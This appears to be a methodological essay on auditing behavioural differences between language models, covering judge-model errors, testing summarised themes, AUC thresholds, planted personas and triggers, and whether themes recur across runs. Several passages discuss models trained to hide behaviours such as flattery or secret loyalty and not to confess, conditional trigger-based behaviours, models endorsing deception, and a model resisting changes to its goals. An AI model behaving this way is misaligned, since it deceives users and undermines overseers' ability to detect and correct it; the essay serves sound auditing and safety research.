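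Analysing disagreements can expose such a rule if the analysis starts before the rule has removed them. The auditor should keep the labels from the trial rounds and let coders answer "unclear". Someone then reads the contested outputs and sorts them by the cause of the disagreement. A coder may have missed a sentence, the output may support two readings, or the rule may exclude something that the theme was supposed to cover. After rewriting a rule, the auditor can check which labels changed. If nearly all of them went from "unclear" to "no", the rule has settled the cases, but the new labels may be wrong.

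Disagreement between models can help reviewers decide which outputs to read first. If a share p of the models labels a text "yes", then 2 × p × (1 − p) measures how divided they are, from 0 when they all agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, this measure averaged 0.075 on texts where the three researchers were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not.

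Some outputs will stay ambiguous under any sensible codebook. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for these, counting every ambiguous text first as "no" and then as "yes". Suppose an auditor has 1,000 outputs from each of two models. The old model has 40 clear cases of endorsing deception and 15 ambiguous ones, so its rate is between 4.0% and 5.5%. The new model has 60 clear cases and 25 ambiguous ones, so its rate is between 6.0% and 8.5%. Among these outputs, the new model's rate is higher however anyone reads the ambiguous cases. If the old model had 30 ambiguous outputs instead of 15, its range would reach 7.0% and overlap with the new model's, so the ambiguity alone could account for the difference.

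### How coding errors change a conclusion

A coder can label most outputs correctly and still be wrong about whether behaviour changed. Suppose an old and a new model each endorse deception in 4% of their outputs, and a judge model detects 90% of these cases in both. It wrongly flags 2% of the old model's other outputs but 5% of the new model's, because the new model often prints survey items about lying. The judge's labels would show a rise from 5.5% to 8.4%, although the true rate stayed at 4% and about 96% of all the labels were correct.

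*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this kind of problem changes the conclusions of research. The researchers used 18 language models, with several prompts for each task, to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, which is also how an audit compares two models. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached using human labels.

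GPT-4o had the lowest overall error, but it still produced a statistically significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and it missed or reversed 36% of the differences the human labels did show. These rates average 31%, compared with about 50% for the smallest models. Mistakes were most common when a result was close to the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it.

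In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. An auditor who tried several models and prompts and reported the most striking result could therefore support almost any claim, and a reader who saw only the final choice could not tell. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

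These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The human reference was also unusually clean, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. They found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion, but removing the disputed texts had left agreement perfect on most of the tasks where they could measure it, so there was little variation to study.

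Human labels gave the best protection against false positives. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, false positives occurred in about 10% of cases, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and machine labels without a statistical correction. But such a small sample misses many real differences, especially in rare behaviours. An auditor who needs machine labels to cover more outputs can have people label a random sample from each model, without knowing which model wrote each output, and then check whether the judge's rates of false alarms and misses differ between the two models.

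## Testing each theme against the models' outputs

A hypothesis that passes a held-out test usually contains several claims but receives only one score. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses "often bundle multiple correlated behavioral differences". The summariser then separates these claims and sorts them into themes. The themes are easier to read than the hypotheses, but some may be based on claims that contributed nothing to the score.

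### One score for several claims

Suppose an auditor asks two models for workplace advice, and a language model writes this hypothesis: "Model 2 gives numbered steps, refers to company policy more often, and excuses small lies more readily." The auditor tests it on 100 held-out outputs from each model. The table shows how many outputs have each feature, and the AUC that a perfect yes/no judge would get from that feature alone.

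| Claim | Model 1 | Model 2 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives numbered steps | 10 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Refers to company policy | 20 | 24 | 0.52 |
| Excuses small lies | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

A judge given the whole hypothesis could reach an AUC of about 0.75 just by looking for numbered steps, because the AUC for a yes/no feature is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two models' rates. The summariser might then write "Model 2 is more tolerant of dishonesty" and cite this hypothesis. The citation would be accurate and the hypothesis would have passed its test, but the theme would be false.

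Judges that compare two answers side by side have the same problem. Kempf and colleagues instruct theirs to split each hypothesis into criteria and prefer the answer that clearly satisfies more of them. If the criteria were numbered steps, a mention of company policy and excusing a lie, an answer that met the first two would beat one that met only the third.

The published results contain a similar case. In a third study, Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Their summary table lists 18 patterns, all drawn from ten hypotheses. One hypothesis supports 13 of the patterns, including blanks left in answers, wrong dates, self-contradiction and absurd stories. That hypothesis has a single AUC of at most 0.644, the highest in that study, and nobody tested the 13 patterns separately.

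Another of the 18 patterns is that "offensive or threatening content appears". It rests on one hypothesis about prompts on musicians, which has an AUC of 0.572. According to that hypothesis, the original model writes about Guitar Hero and Western artists, while the modified one writes about gossip, court cases and K-pop, and produces one threatening quote. The score probably came mostly from the gossip and the K-pop. GPT-5 had read 20 outputs from each model. If threats appeared in one in 20 of the modified model's outputs and never in the original's, a judge that spotted every threat and guessed on the rest would reach an AUC of only 0.525. For that judge to reach 0.572, threats would have to appear in about 14% of the modified model's answers about musicians.

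If a dozen hypotheses from different groups of prompts all mention excuses for deception, one odd output can't explain the theme. But GPT-5 wrote all of the hypotheses, so if it tends to mistake a survey item printed in an output for an endorsement, it will repeat that mistake.

### Tracing a theme to its evidence

The first check needs no new data. The auditor looks up every hypothesis cited for a theme, confirms that it passed, and reads it to see whether it makes the same claim as the theme, about the right model.

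Counting the hypotheses cited for a theme quickly shows how much support it has. In the table for the distilled model, one theme is that the model accepts regular updates, reports errors and allows some changes to its goals, while the original resists revealing or changing its goals. This difference would matter a great deal to a safety auditor, but the table supports it with only one of the 108 or so hypotheses that passed on the Persona prompts. That hypothesis came from a single category of statements, so it may be weak evidence of the model's behaviour elsewhere.

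Citations can also contain errors. A text copy of the table for the edited model cites BOLD hypothesis "4011" for a pattern about religious and marketing content, but the BOLD prompts produced only 50 hypotheses. The number is very probably "40, 11" with a comma lost in typesetting or in conversion from the PDF. Several other entries have lost commas at line breaks, and the table also cites hypothesis 40 for a separate pattern about religion. Readers can check this in the supplementary file, where Pope and colleagues released all the validated hypotheses. This error is harmless, but an invented citation would look much the same, and a short program could flag both.

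Readers should be able to trace each theme back to the model outputs that support it. *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data* (2026) describes a system for interview transcripts that gives each quotation a permanent ID linked to its place in the transcript. Each theme is linked to its subthemes, then to codes and quotations, so a reader can trace it back to what someone said. An audit could link its themes to outputs and their prompts in the same way.

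A language model can do some of the checking. In *Auto-TA* (2025), an evaluator model retrieves the quotations cited for each theme and judges whether the theme is consistent with them. This should catch a theme that reverses a finding or has little to do with its evidence. It wouldn't catch the false theme about dishonesty, because four of model 2's outputs do excuse small lies. Catching that theme would also require checking model 1's outputs, four of which also excuse small lies.

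### Testing the theme itself

If a theme passes tracing, the auditor can test it like a hypothesis. The auditor first splits the theme into single claims. "Ethical drift" would become at least three: that the edited model more often endorses gaining dominance, more often excuses harm, and more often excuses deception. A judge then scores outputs from both models against one claim at a time, without knowing which model produced them.

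Themes have to be tested on new outputs. The held-out data from the hypothesis test can't be reused, because the surviving hypotheses scored well on it partly by luck, and a theme built from them would benefit from the same luck. The simplest solution is to divide the prompts into three sets at the start, one for writing hypotheses, one for testing them and one for testing themes.

Pope and colleagues give an approximation for how high an AUC must be to count as significant:

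smallest significant AUC ≈ 0.5 + z / √(3N)

Here N is the total number of outputs judged, half from each model, and z depends on how strict the test is. For one claim tested at the 5% level, z is 1.645. For several claims, the auditor can divide the 5% by the number of claims, which raises z. The formula follows from the standard deviation of the AUC, which is about 1/√(3N) if the models don't differ and no scores are tied.

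| Claims tested | z | 200 outputs | 400 outputs | 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.645 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 2.128 | 0.587 | 0.561 | 0.539 |
| 15 | 2.713 | 0.611 | 0.578 | 0.550 |
| 135 | 3.375 | 0.638 | 0.598 | 0.562 |

Testing a few themes is therefore easier than testing 135 hypotheses, because the correction is milder. But a claim whose true AUC is exactly at the threshold will fail the test about half the time, so the auditor needs more outputs than the table indicates. The hand-shortened hypothesis about spending every resource had an AUC of 0.562. An auditor testing three claims would need about 760 outputs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. At the token counts and prices that Pope and colleagues report, the judge would cost about six cents per claim, so cost should not prevent auditors from testing themes.

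The AUC is a poor measure for rare behaviours. Suppose model 2 excuses deception in 17 of 500 outputs and model 1 never does. If the judge gives the other outputs roughly random scores between 0 and 100, the AUC will be about 0.517, which is not significant even with 1,000 outputs. Yet if the two models were equally likely to produce such outputs, all 17 would come from model 2 only about one time in 131,000. For a rare claim, the auditor should ask the judge a yes/no question and compare the counts.

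Themes also need testing on different kinds of prompt, because a single average would hide whether a behaviour appears everywhere or depends on the subject. One of the hypotheses behind "topic drift" is that the edited model turns entertainers into political figures. This hypothesis scored 0.877 on prompts like those in GPT-5's input when it wrote the hypothesis, but only 0.555 on other BOLD prompts. Another hypothesis, which included the claim that the distilled model reasons step by step, scored 0.919 on its own category and 0.952 on the other Persona categories.

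The result also depends on the judge. When Pope and colleagues reran the editing study with other judge models, the number of hypotheses that passed fell from about 88 of 200 with Qwen3-Next to 50 with GPT-5-nano and 42 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With all three judges, the results indicated that distillation had changed its model more than editing had. A theme that passes with only one judge may still be true, since some judges are better at detecting subtle differences, but it deserves a closer reading before anyone reports it.

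### Reporting accuracy and frequency

A significant AUC shows that a difference probably exists, but readers also want to know how often it appears. Kempf and colleagues measure this with a judge that sees both models' answers to a held-out prompt. For each prompt, the judge decides which answer shows the behaviour more strongly, or that neither does. They calculate two numbers:

- Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picks one of the answers.
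- Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it picks the model that the hypothesis names.

The table gives four of their results for the model trained on risky financial advice, tested on 500 prompts.

| What the fine-tuned model does, according to the hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, or advice against common best practice, often in an overconfident or simplified way | 17.2% | 96.5% |
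| Promotes aggressive or rapid growth, often in business, and uses more pronouns that refer back | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Makes up facts or details | 39.1% | 71.3% |

The perfect accuracy in the first row comes from only about 17 prompts, so the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is near 80%. A judge with a true accuracy of 80.5% would still pick the right model on all 17 prompts about 2.5% of the time. In the third row, the judge was right on 14 of 17, and the lower end is about 57%, not much better than guessing. Auditors who report accuracy should also report the number of prompts.

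The first two rows seem to describe much the same habit, but the second is five times as frequent. Its wording is broader, because advice can be counter-intuitive without being harmful. If a summariser merged the two into a theme called "harmful advice" and kept the second row's 17.2%, it would greatly overstate how often the model gives harmful advice. After rewording a theme, the auditor has to measure its frequency again.

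In the last row, the judge picked the fine-tuned model on about 139 prompts and the original on about 56. "Makes things up more often" would be a fair description, but "makes things up" alone would suggest that the original doesn't.

Frequency measures how often the judge prefers one model's answer to the other's, not how often either model shows a behaviour. If both models gave equally dangerous advice on a prompt, the judge would have no reason to prefer either answer, and the prompt would not count. A low frequency could therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that both models show it equally. The instructions can also raise frequency, because the judge must try four tie-breaking rules before it answers "neither". Alongside accuracy and frequency, an audit report should give the rate at which each model shows the behaviour, which requires judging the outputs one at a time.

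### Counting without a judge

For some themes, a simple program can replace the judge. Kempf and colleagues used a text search to count Gemini's tables and found a rise of 13.2 percentage points. The judge's frequency for the same hypothesis was 11.4%. The two measures are not identical, but they are close, which is a good sign that the judge was responding to real tables. A search for mathematical notation showed that the share of answers containing it rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

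A program could test two of the three themes about the edited Llama model. It could count outputs that contain "strongly agree" or "on a scale of 1 to 5", and outputs that mention Belarus, Albania or the USSR when the prompt doesn't. It would give the same counts every time, and a reader could rerun it. The auditor should read a sample of the matches, because a search for "agree" would also find "I agree with you".

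A text search can't count ethical drift, but it can help test whether the theme comes from printed survey items. Suppose a judge decides that the edited model endorses harm in 9% of its outputs and the original in 5%. The auditor searches for every output that contains a rating scale or answer options, removes it, and recalculates the rates. If both rates are now 5%, the theme probably reflects the survey format. If they are still 9% and 5%, survey items don't explain the difference.

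### Looking for counterexamples

Random held-out outputs rarely include the cases that would best distinguish a theme from competing themes, so the auditor has to create some, as the diffing agents do. In one test, Google DeepMind made a model reply in French whenever the prompt was under 30 words. The agent reported that the model used French for English prompts under about 175 characters and English for those over about 180. To be that precise, the agent almost certainly had to try prompts on both sides of the limit.

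To test the theme "more willing to justify deception", an auditor could write prompts in which lying would clearly hurt someone, prompts in which it would spare someone's feelings, and prompts that ask for an opinion without survey language. If the edited model excuses only lies that spare someone's feelings, and the original model does too, the auditor should rewrite or drop the theme. The auditor should also look for outputs in which the original model justifies deception, since a summary of changes may leave them out.

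A person should read the cases that decide whether a theme holds. Kempf and colleagues found that their judge could treat nearly identical sentences differently. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that one assumed a female user and the other merely explained local customs. They conclude that manual verification "remains essential" for high-impact hypotheses. For an auditor with little time, that means starting with the themes that would change a decision to release the model.

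### Identical models

Besides checking individual themes, an auditor can test the whole procedure on cases where the right answer is known, starting with a comparison of one model with itself. The auditor samples two sets of outputs from the model, labels them as model 1 and model 2, and runs every step through to the summary. Any theme in that summary is false, because both sets came from the same model.

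Google DeepMind had its agents compare identical models and describes the rate of false findings as low. Pope and colleagues came close to this test in their Harry Potter study, though their models were not identical. None of the 135 hypotheses from the Persona prompts passed in any of three runs, which they take as evidence that the pipeline does not "hallucinate differences". This is good evidence for the statistical test, but it doesn't test the summariser, which receives only hypotheses that have passed.

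The test on identical models is more revealing for methods that ask a language model for the most interesting differences and check little afterwards, because a model asked for differences will usually list some. One run without false themes isn't enough. If 20 runs produce none, the method could still produce false themes in as many as 14% of runs (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). After 50 such runs, the limit would be about 6%.

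### Planted personas

A procedure that reports nothing would pass the identical-model test, so the auditor also needs to test models with a known difference. Pope and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both models, but instructed one copy to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as being narcissistic, interested in maths or opposed to immigration. They tested 36 traits, with four runs each. In every run, the pipeline wrote one hypothesis for each of the 35 prompt categories not about that trait. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each validated hypothesis described the trait.

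Every run produced at least one matching hypothesis. This is a lenient standard, because each run had about 35 chances to succeed. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted just 5% of unrelated hypotheses, and did so independently, 83% of runs would count as successes even if the pipeline had found nothing relevant. It is more informative that an average of 65% of the categories produced a matching hypothesis.

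Recovery rates varied widely between traits. A wish to influence the world was recovered from 88% of categories and Confucian beliefs from 87%, but opposition to immigration from only 38% and opposition to LGBTQ rights from 10%. Pope and colleagues think the model was reluctant to express the last two. Other traits, such as atheism (48%) and support for gun rights (46%), appeared mainly when the prompts raised a related subject. Safety auditors are probably more interested in traits that a model expresses reluctantly, or only on certain subjects, than in traits that appear in most categories.

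Judges did not always agree on whether a hypothesis matched. Two of the researchers independently judged 60 hypotheses, half of which Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted. The kappa for agreement was 0.55 between the two researchers, and 0.67 and 0.53 between Gemini and each of them. Gemini therefore agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with each other, but all three agreed on only 41 of the 60 hypotheses. With a different judge, the 65% could easily have been several points higher or lower.

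Hypotheses that didn't match the trait had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. A description can therefore separate two models very well without naming the change that someone made. One reason may be that the instructions told the model to speak as a survey respondent with its own opinions, while the unmodified copy often introduced itself as an AI without opinions. A hypothesis that mentioned only this difference could separate the two models for nearly any persona.

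This experiment did not summarise its hypotheses into themes. If three or four of 35 hypotheses mention hostility to LGBTQ people, a summariser might make that a theme or drop it in favour of the more common contrast between a person and an AI. An auditor can test this by giving the summariser the hypotheses from a planted change and checking whether the final list of themes names the planted trait.

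### Planted triggers

Personas affect every answer, but some changes appear only under certain conditions. Google DeepMind tested its agents on such conditional changes by combining seven triggers with three behaviours. The triggers included a short prompt, a mention of an animal and a spelling mistake. The behaviours were replying in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. The model received its secret instruction only when another language model confirmed the trigger was present, so its answers to other prompts stayed normal.

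A finding earned half a point for the correct trigger and half for the correct behaviour, or a quarter for a narrower version of either. For example, an agent that noticed only "maths" in place of "math" would get a quarter point when the correct answer was British spelling. Agents often solved a case fully or in part. In one failure, where the trigger was a spelling mistake, the agent reported only that one model called itself Gemini and the other didn't. None of the 50 starting prompts contained a spelling mistake that fitted the trigger, so the agent would have had to think of adding one.

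A related test with subtler changes shows the agents' weakness with triggers. The model had a planted behaviour of switching the indentation of Python code whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent reported the different indentation but not that mentioning an animal triggered it. In an audit, this mistake would present a conditional behaviour as a general one, and a developer who tested for it on ordinary prompts might conclude that the report was wrong. Google DeepMind cautions that the agents' weakness may reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose.

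### From planted changes to natural ones

A high recovery rate for planted changes shows that a procedure can work, but not how often it will work on a model retrained for ordinary reasons. One problem is that changes differ in size. Validated hypotheses about the personas had an average AUC of 0.94, while those about the edited model on similar prompts averaged 0.63. Detecting differences as large as those between personas is only weak evidence that a procedure can detect differences as small as the edited model's.

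How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily an audit finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent found the behaviour more easily when the model had learned it from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Further training against confession made the behaviour even harder to find. These audits looked for one hidden behaviour instead of summarising many differences, but the recovery rate for summaries probably also depends on the training method, not only on the audit.

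Fine-tuning can also leave signs that natural changes lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with the original model's on the first few words of unrelated text, and the difference alone often revealed the subject. An agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. The researchers suspect overfitting, since mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the signs. They warn that such models may not be realistic stand-ins for models trained more broadly. Their evidence is from the models' internal activity, so it doesn't show that planted changes are also too easy to find in outputs.

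Fine-tuning can make the planted change harder to find in a model's outputs. When Google DeepMind gave its agents the model that assumes its user is a woman, the agents reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the speaker is an AI. Spot checks suggested that these differences were real, but none was the planted one. The result would be a complete failure if only the planted behaviour counted, but would include several successes if all true findings counted. The auditor should decide which score to use before running the test.

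Diluting a planted change would make the test more realistic. An auditor could replace most of a persona model's outputs with outputs from the unmodified model. If a hypothesis has an AUC of 0.94 on the undiluted outputs, keeping 29% of them would lower it to about 0.63, the level of the editing study. Repeating this at 20%, 10% and 5% would show roughly how rare a behaviour can become before it disappears from the summary. A natural change might instead be faint in every answer, so the auditor should also try weaker versions of the instruction, such as "slightly more willing than usual to excuse a lie".

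## Repeating the analysis to see whether the themes return

Testing a theme can show that it is true, but not that a second analysis would report it. If a summariser names "ethical drift" in one run and omits it in the next, what an auditor reads depends partly on chance. Checking for this requires repeating the analysis and comparing the lists of themes.

### Four kinds of repetition

| What the auditor repeats | What changes | What a different list would suggest |
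|---|---|---|
| The analysis, with the same outputs, models and settings | Nothing except chance | The language models that write the hypotheses and themes are inconsistent |
| The analysis, with new outputs from both audited models | The sample of behaviour | Some themes came from a few unusual outputs |
| The analysis, with a different summariser or judge model | The analyst | Some themes reflect the habits of one language model |
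| The analysis, by a different team starting from the raw outputs | Every decision after collecting the outputs | Some themes depend on how the first team grouped, coded or selected |

The first kind of repeat, running the same summariser again, takes the least work and should come first because the others are hard to interpret without it. If two runs of the same summariser share only half their themes, and an auditor then switches to another summariser and again finds half in common, the auditor can't tell whether the switch had any effect. For the same reason, the auditor should change one thing at a time.

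Repeating the analysis on new outputs from the original prompts tests only whether the models' first answers were typical. Using new prompts also tests whether the theme extends beyond the original prompts.

Having a different team repeat the analysis is the most demanding check, but if that team starts from the same raw outputs, any fault in how the first team collected them will affect both analyses. For example, if the first team cut the answers short, both teams will miss whatever came after the cut.

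### Matching two lists of themes

Themes from two runs rarely have the same wording, so the auditor has to match them by meaning. The table shows two invented summaries of the edited Llama model, one with six themes and one with seven.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Same behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Turns prompts into questionnaires | Adds rating scales and answer keys | Yes |
| Detours into Eastern European politics | Brings up Belarus, Albania and the USSR | Yes |
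| Justifies deception more often | Excuses lies more readily | Yes |
| Sometimes says it is human | Claims to be a person | Yes |
| Adopts a clinical tone | Gives users diagnostic labels | Related |
| Inserts religious or marketing content | Tells unrelated stories about celebrities | Only in being off topic |
| | Gets dates wrong | No counterpart |

Four themes match, so the two lists contain 6 + 7 − 4 = 9 distinct themes. The Jaccard index is the share of these themes that appear in both lists, which is 4/9, or 0.44. The Dice index instead divides the number of matches by the average length of the lists, which gives 4/6.5, or 0.62. A report has to name the index it uses, because the Dice index makes the same lists look much more similar.

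A looser matching rule raises both figures without any change in the lists:

| Rule for a match | Matches | Distinct themes | Jaccard | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Related behaviour | 5 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Same broad subject | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The choice of matching threshold has just as large an effect in real data. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked language models to find themes in customer feedback and repeated each request about ten times. They compared answers by converting the theme names into embeddings and measuring their cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. Two themes matched if their similarity was at least 0.82, and each theme could match only one in the other list. Their main measure, theme churn, is 1 minus the Dice index, so higher churn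 means fewer matches. For one set of answers from Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.55 at this threshold, 0.36 at a threshold of 0.76, and 0.81 at a threshold of 0.90. Depending on the threshold, a reader could conclude from the same answers that most themes return or that few do.

One-to-one matching stops a vague theme from matching everything, but it treats a split theme as a disagreement. If one run reports "assessment reframing" and another has separate themes for rating scales and diagnostic labels, one of those two will be left unmatched and look new. Analysts often differ in how finely they divide themes. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), the language model produced fewer and much larger themes than a human analyst.

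*Position* (2025), a paper on analysing clinical transcripts, proposes measures that allow for this when comparing machine and human themes. Coverage is the share of human themes with a close enough machine theme, and novelty is the share of machine themes with no human counterpart. An auditor comparing two runs could calculate coverage in both directions, which in the example gives 4 of 6 for run 1 and 4 of 7 for run 2.

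A worse problem with automatic matching is that it can miss the direction of a change. Embeddings mainly reflect the subject of a sentence, so "more willing to deceive" and "less willing to deceive" can look nearly identical. In the summaries published by Pope and colleagues, the distilled model stays on the subject and rejects harm more consistently than its original, while the edited model drifts off the subject and endorses harm more often. Matching by subject would pair two of the three themes in each summary, giving an overlap of 0.50 (two shared themes out of four distinct ones). That is higher than in the invented example, although the summaries describe different models that changed in opposite ways.

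A person therefore needs to check the matches without knowing which run each theme came from or how similar the program rated the pair. For each pair, the checker decides whether both themes describe the same behaviour in the same model. Some pairs should be ones the program rejected, because a checker who sees only proposed matches can't find the matches the program missed. Others should come from an unrelated audit that used the same prompts. If the checker accepts many of those, the matching rule is too loose, or the themes are general enough to fit almost any pair of models.

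### How often themes return

Bagal and colleagues provide the best recent figures. They gave eight models 100 records of customer feedback and asked for the top five reasons for writing, the top three problems and the most wanted features. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two lists of five themes share about two themes at a churn of 0.62, and usually one or none at 0.88.

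The requests for a "top five" or "top three" probably made this worse. A theme that ranks near the cut-off can drop out of one run and return in the next, even if the model identified it both times. A safety report that reduces fifteen patterns to three themes has the same weakness. Comparing the longer tables behind the summaries would show whether a missing theme was absent from the analysis or just ranked too low to be included.

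Analysing more records did not reduce churn. With Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.55 at 100 records, 0.62 at 1,000 and 0.73 at 5,000. The last figure is weak evidence that churn keeps rising, because it comes from only nine usable answers and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 1.00. But these results give no reason to expect a larger sample of outputs to stabilise a summary.

Splitting the records between calls did not reliably help either. Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.77 when it read all 1,000 records at once, and 0.84 when ten copies each read 100 records and an eleventh call merged their answers. Splitting lowered churn for the question about the reasons customers gave, but raised it for the other two questions. Many auditing pipelines also analyse groups of outputs separately and merge the results, so the effect of splitting is worth testing there.

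Bagal and colleagues also tried telling the model to be consistent. One of their three prompts asked for standard labels, stable boundaries between themes and fixed rules for breaking ties. This prompt had the lowest churn of the three, but it still averaged 0.80 across the two ways of dividing the work.

A fixed list of categories gave much more consistent results. An agent that looked up themes in an existing taxonomy of already labelled records had a churn of 0.10, and whenever a theme returned, its count was the same. When Opus read the records afresh, the counts for returning themes differed by an average of 24% of the larger count. But much of the agent's stability comes from difficult decisions made beforehand. Bagal and colleagues acknowledge that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back, and that a system can repeat a wrong answer.

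Once the themes exist, an auditor can make the counts far easier to repeat by using a codebook of fixed definitions and a judge model to apply it. The codebook can't show whether a fresh search would have found the same themes, so the auditor still has to repeat the search.

### The agreement reported by Jain and colleagues

Jain, Adeyinka and colleagues (2025) report a much more encouraging result in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*. They had three models analyse an interview with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine treatment, and ran each model six times. The average kappa between runs was 0.907 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.853 for GPT-4o and 0.842 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

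The paper describes this kappa as a measure of whether a theme is present or absent in each run. It also lists every theme that appeared in at least half the runs, so readers can check the figures. Six runs form 15 pairs, and two runs agree about a theme if both contain it or neither does.

| Runs containing the theme | Pairs that agree, out of 15 | Gemini themes | GPT-4o themes | Claude themes |
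|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| 1 | 10 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

No Gemini theme appeared in all six runs. A theme that appears in five runs gives agreement in 10 of the 15 pairs of runs, or 0.67, which is the maximum for any theme missing from at least one run. Average agreement for Gemini therefore can't exceed 0.67, however many unlisted themes there were. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so it can't exceed the observed agreement. Yet the lowest kappa that Jain and colleagues report for any pair of Gemini runs is 0.745.

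The same limit applies to GPT-4o. One of Claude's themes appeared in all six runs, but agreement on its four listed themes averages 0.65, and adding themes found in only one or two runs could not raise that average above 0.67. None of the three published kappas can measure agreement on whether these themes were present.

The published numbers suggest what the kappas measure instead. Jain and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between runs: 95.3% for Gemini, 92.6% for GPT-4o and 92.1% for Claude. If these are treated as observed agreement, and chance agreement is set at 50%, the kappa formula gives:

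- Gemini: (0.953 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.906
- GPT-4o: (0.926 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.852
- Claude: (0.921 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.842

These match the published kappas of 0.907, 0.853 and 0.842 to within rounding. The kappas are very probably the cosine similarities rescaled, so the paper's two reliability measures would be a single measure. The conversion may involve some other step, since the paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between the measures and an exact conversion would give 1. The code is public, so running it on the saved themes should show how the kappas were calculated.

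High cosine similarity is weak evidence that themes return. Any two themes from this interview are likely to mention art, therapy or clients, so their descriptions will look alike even when their meanings differ. Measuring the similarity between different themes within a single run would show how much of the 92% to 95% comes from the shared subject. The similarities themselves are also unclear, because most values in the chart of Gemini's run pairs are between 0.78 and 0.91, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.953.

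The counts in the table are more useful than the kappas. On average, a Gemini run contained 3.8 of the six listed themes, and a pair of runs shared 2.3. This is moderate repetition, measured with older models on a single interview.

Jain and colleagues suggest that themes found in at least five of six runs need minimal human review, but six runs are too few to support this. If a theme appears in five of them, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would return is 36% to nearly 100%.

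Their default rule keeps only themes found in at least half the runs, so an audit that uses it may also miss behaviour that is real but rare. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 3.4% of its outputs and the language model writing a hypothesis reads 20 of them. About half the time, those 20 will include no dangerous advice, so the theme may not return. It is safer to pool the themes from every run and test each one on new outputs. Auditors can then report each theme's test result alongside the number of runs that found it.

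### What the run effect measures

Pope and colleagues describe their pipeline as "highly reproducible". They ran it three times on each of three modified models, which produced 1,800 hypotheses, and calculated how much of the variation in AUC each factor explained. The type of modification explained 36.6%, the prompt set 0.8% and differences between repeated runs 0.02%. The remaining 62.6% came from noise and differences among individual hypotheses.

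The 0.02% means that the average AUC hardly changed between the three runs (0.592, 0.589 and 0.594). But two runs can have the same average without finding the same themes, because each run generates its own hypotheses. If one run produced hypotheses about questionnaires and Albanian politics with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, and another produced hypotheses about religious content and false dates with the same two AUCs, the run effect would be zero. Pope and colleagues specify that the "aggregate results" are indistinguishable, and the data support that claim, but a reader could easily assume it covers the themes as well.

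The published summaries all come from the first of the three runs. This may not matter much for the distilled model, since the number of Persona hypotheses that passed varied little between runs (mean 108, standard deviation 2.5). The number varied more for the edited model (mean 41, standard deviation 12). Many of the edited model's differences were close to the significance threshold, where the Benjamini-Hochberg correction tends to make hypotheses pass or fail together.

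This affects ethical drift more than the other two themes, because 13 of the 14 hypotheses supporting it came from the Persona prompts. Another run might have produced more of these hypotheses, or too few for the summariser to mention the theme.

Pope and colleagues released the validated hypotheses from all three runs, so anyone could easily check whether the themes return by giving each set to the same summariser and comparing the three tables. Summarising the first run's hypotheses several times as well would show how much of the difference between the tables comes from the summariser alone.

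The planted personas provide better evidence of repeatability, because the measurement depends on the content of the hypotheses. Pope and colleagues recorded how often the hypotheses identified each planted trait in four runs with fresh samples of prompts. The choice of persona explained 81.5% of the variation in these recovery rates, and the run explained 0.7%. The pipeline therefore seems to find large, known differences about equally well each time, though the edited model's differences are much fainter.

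### Changing the judge or the summariser

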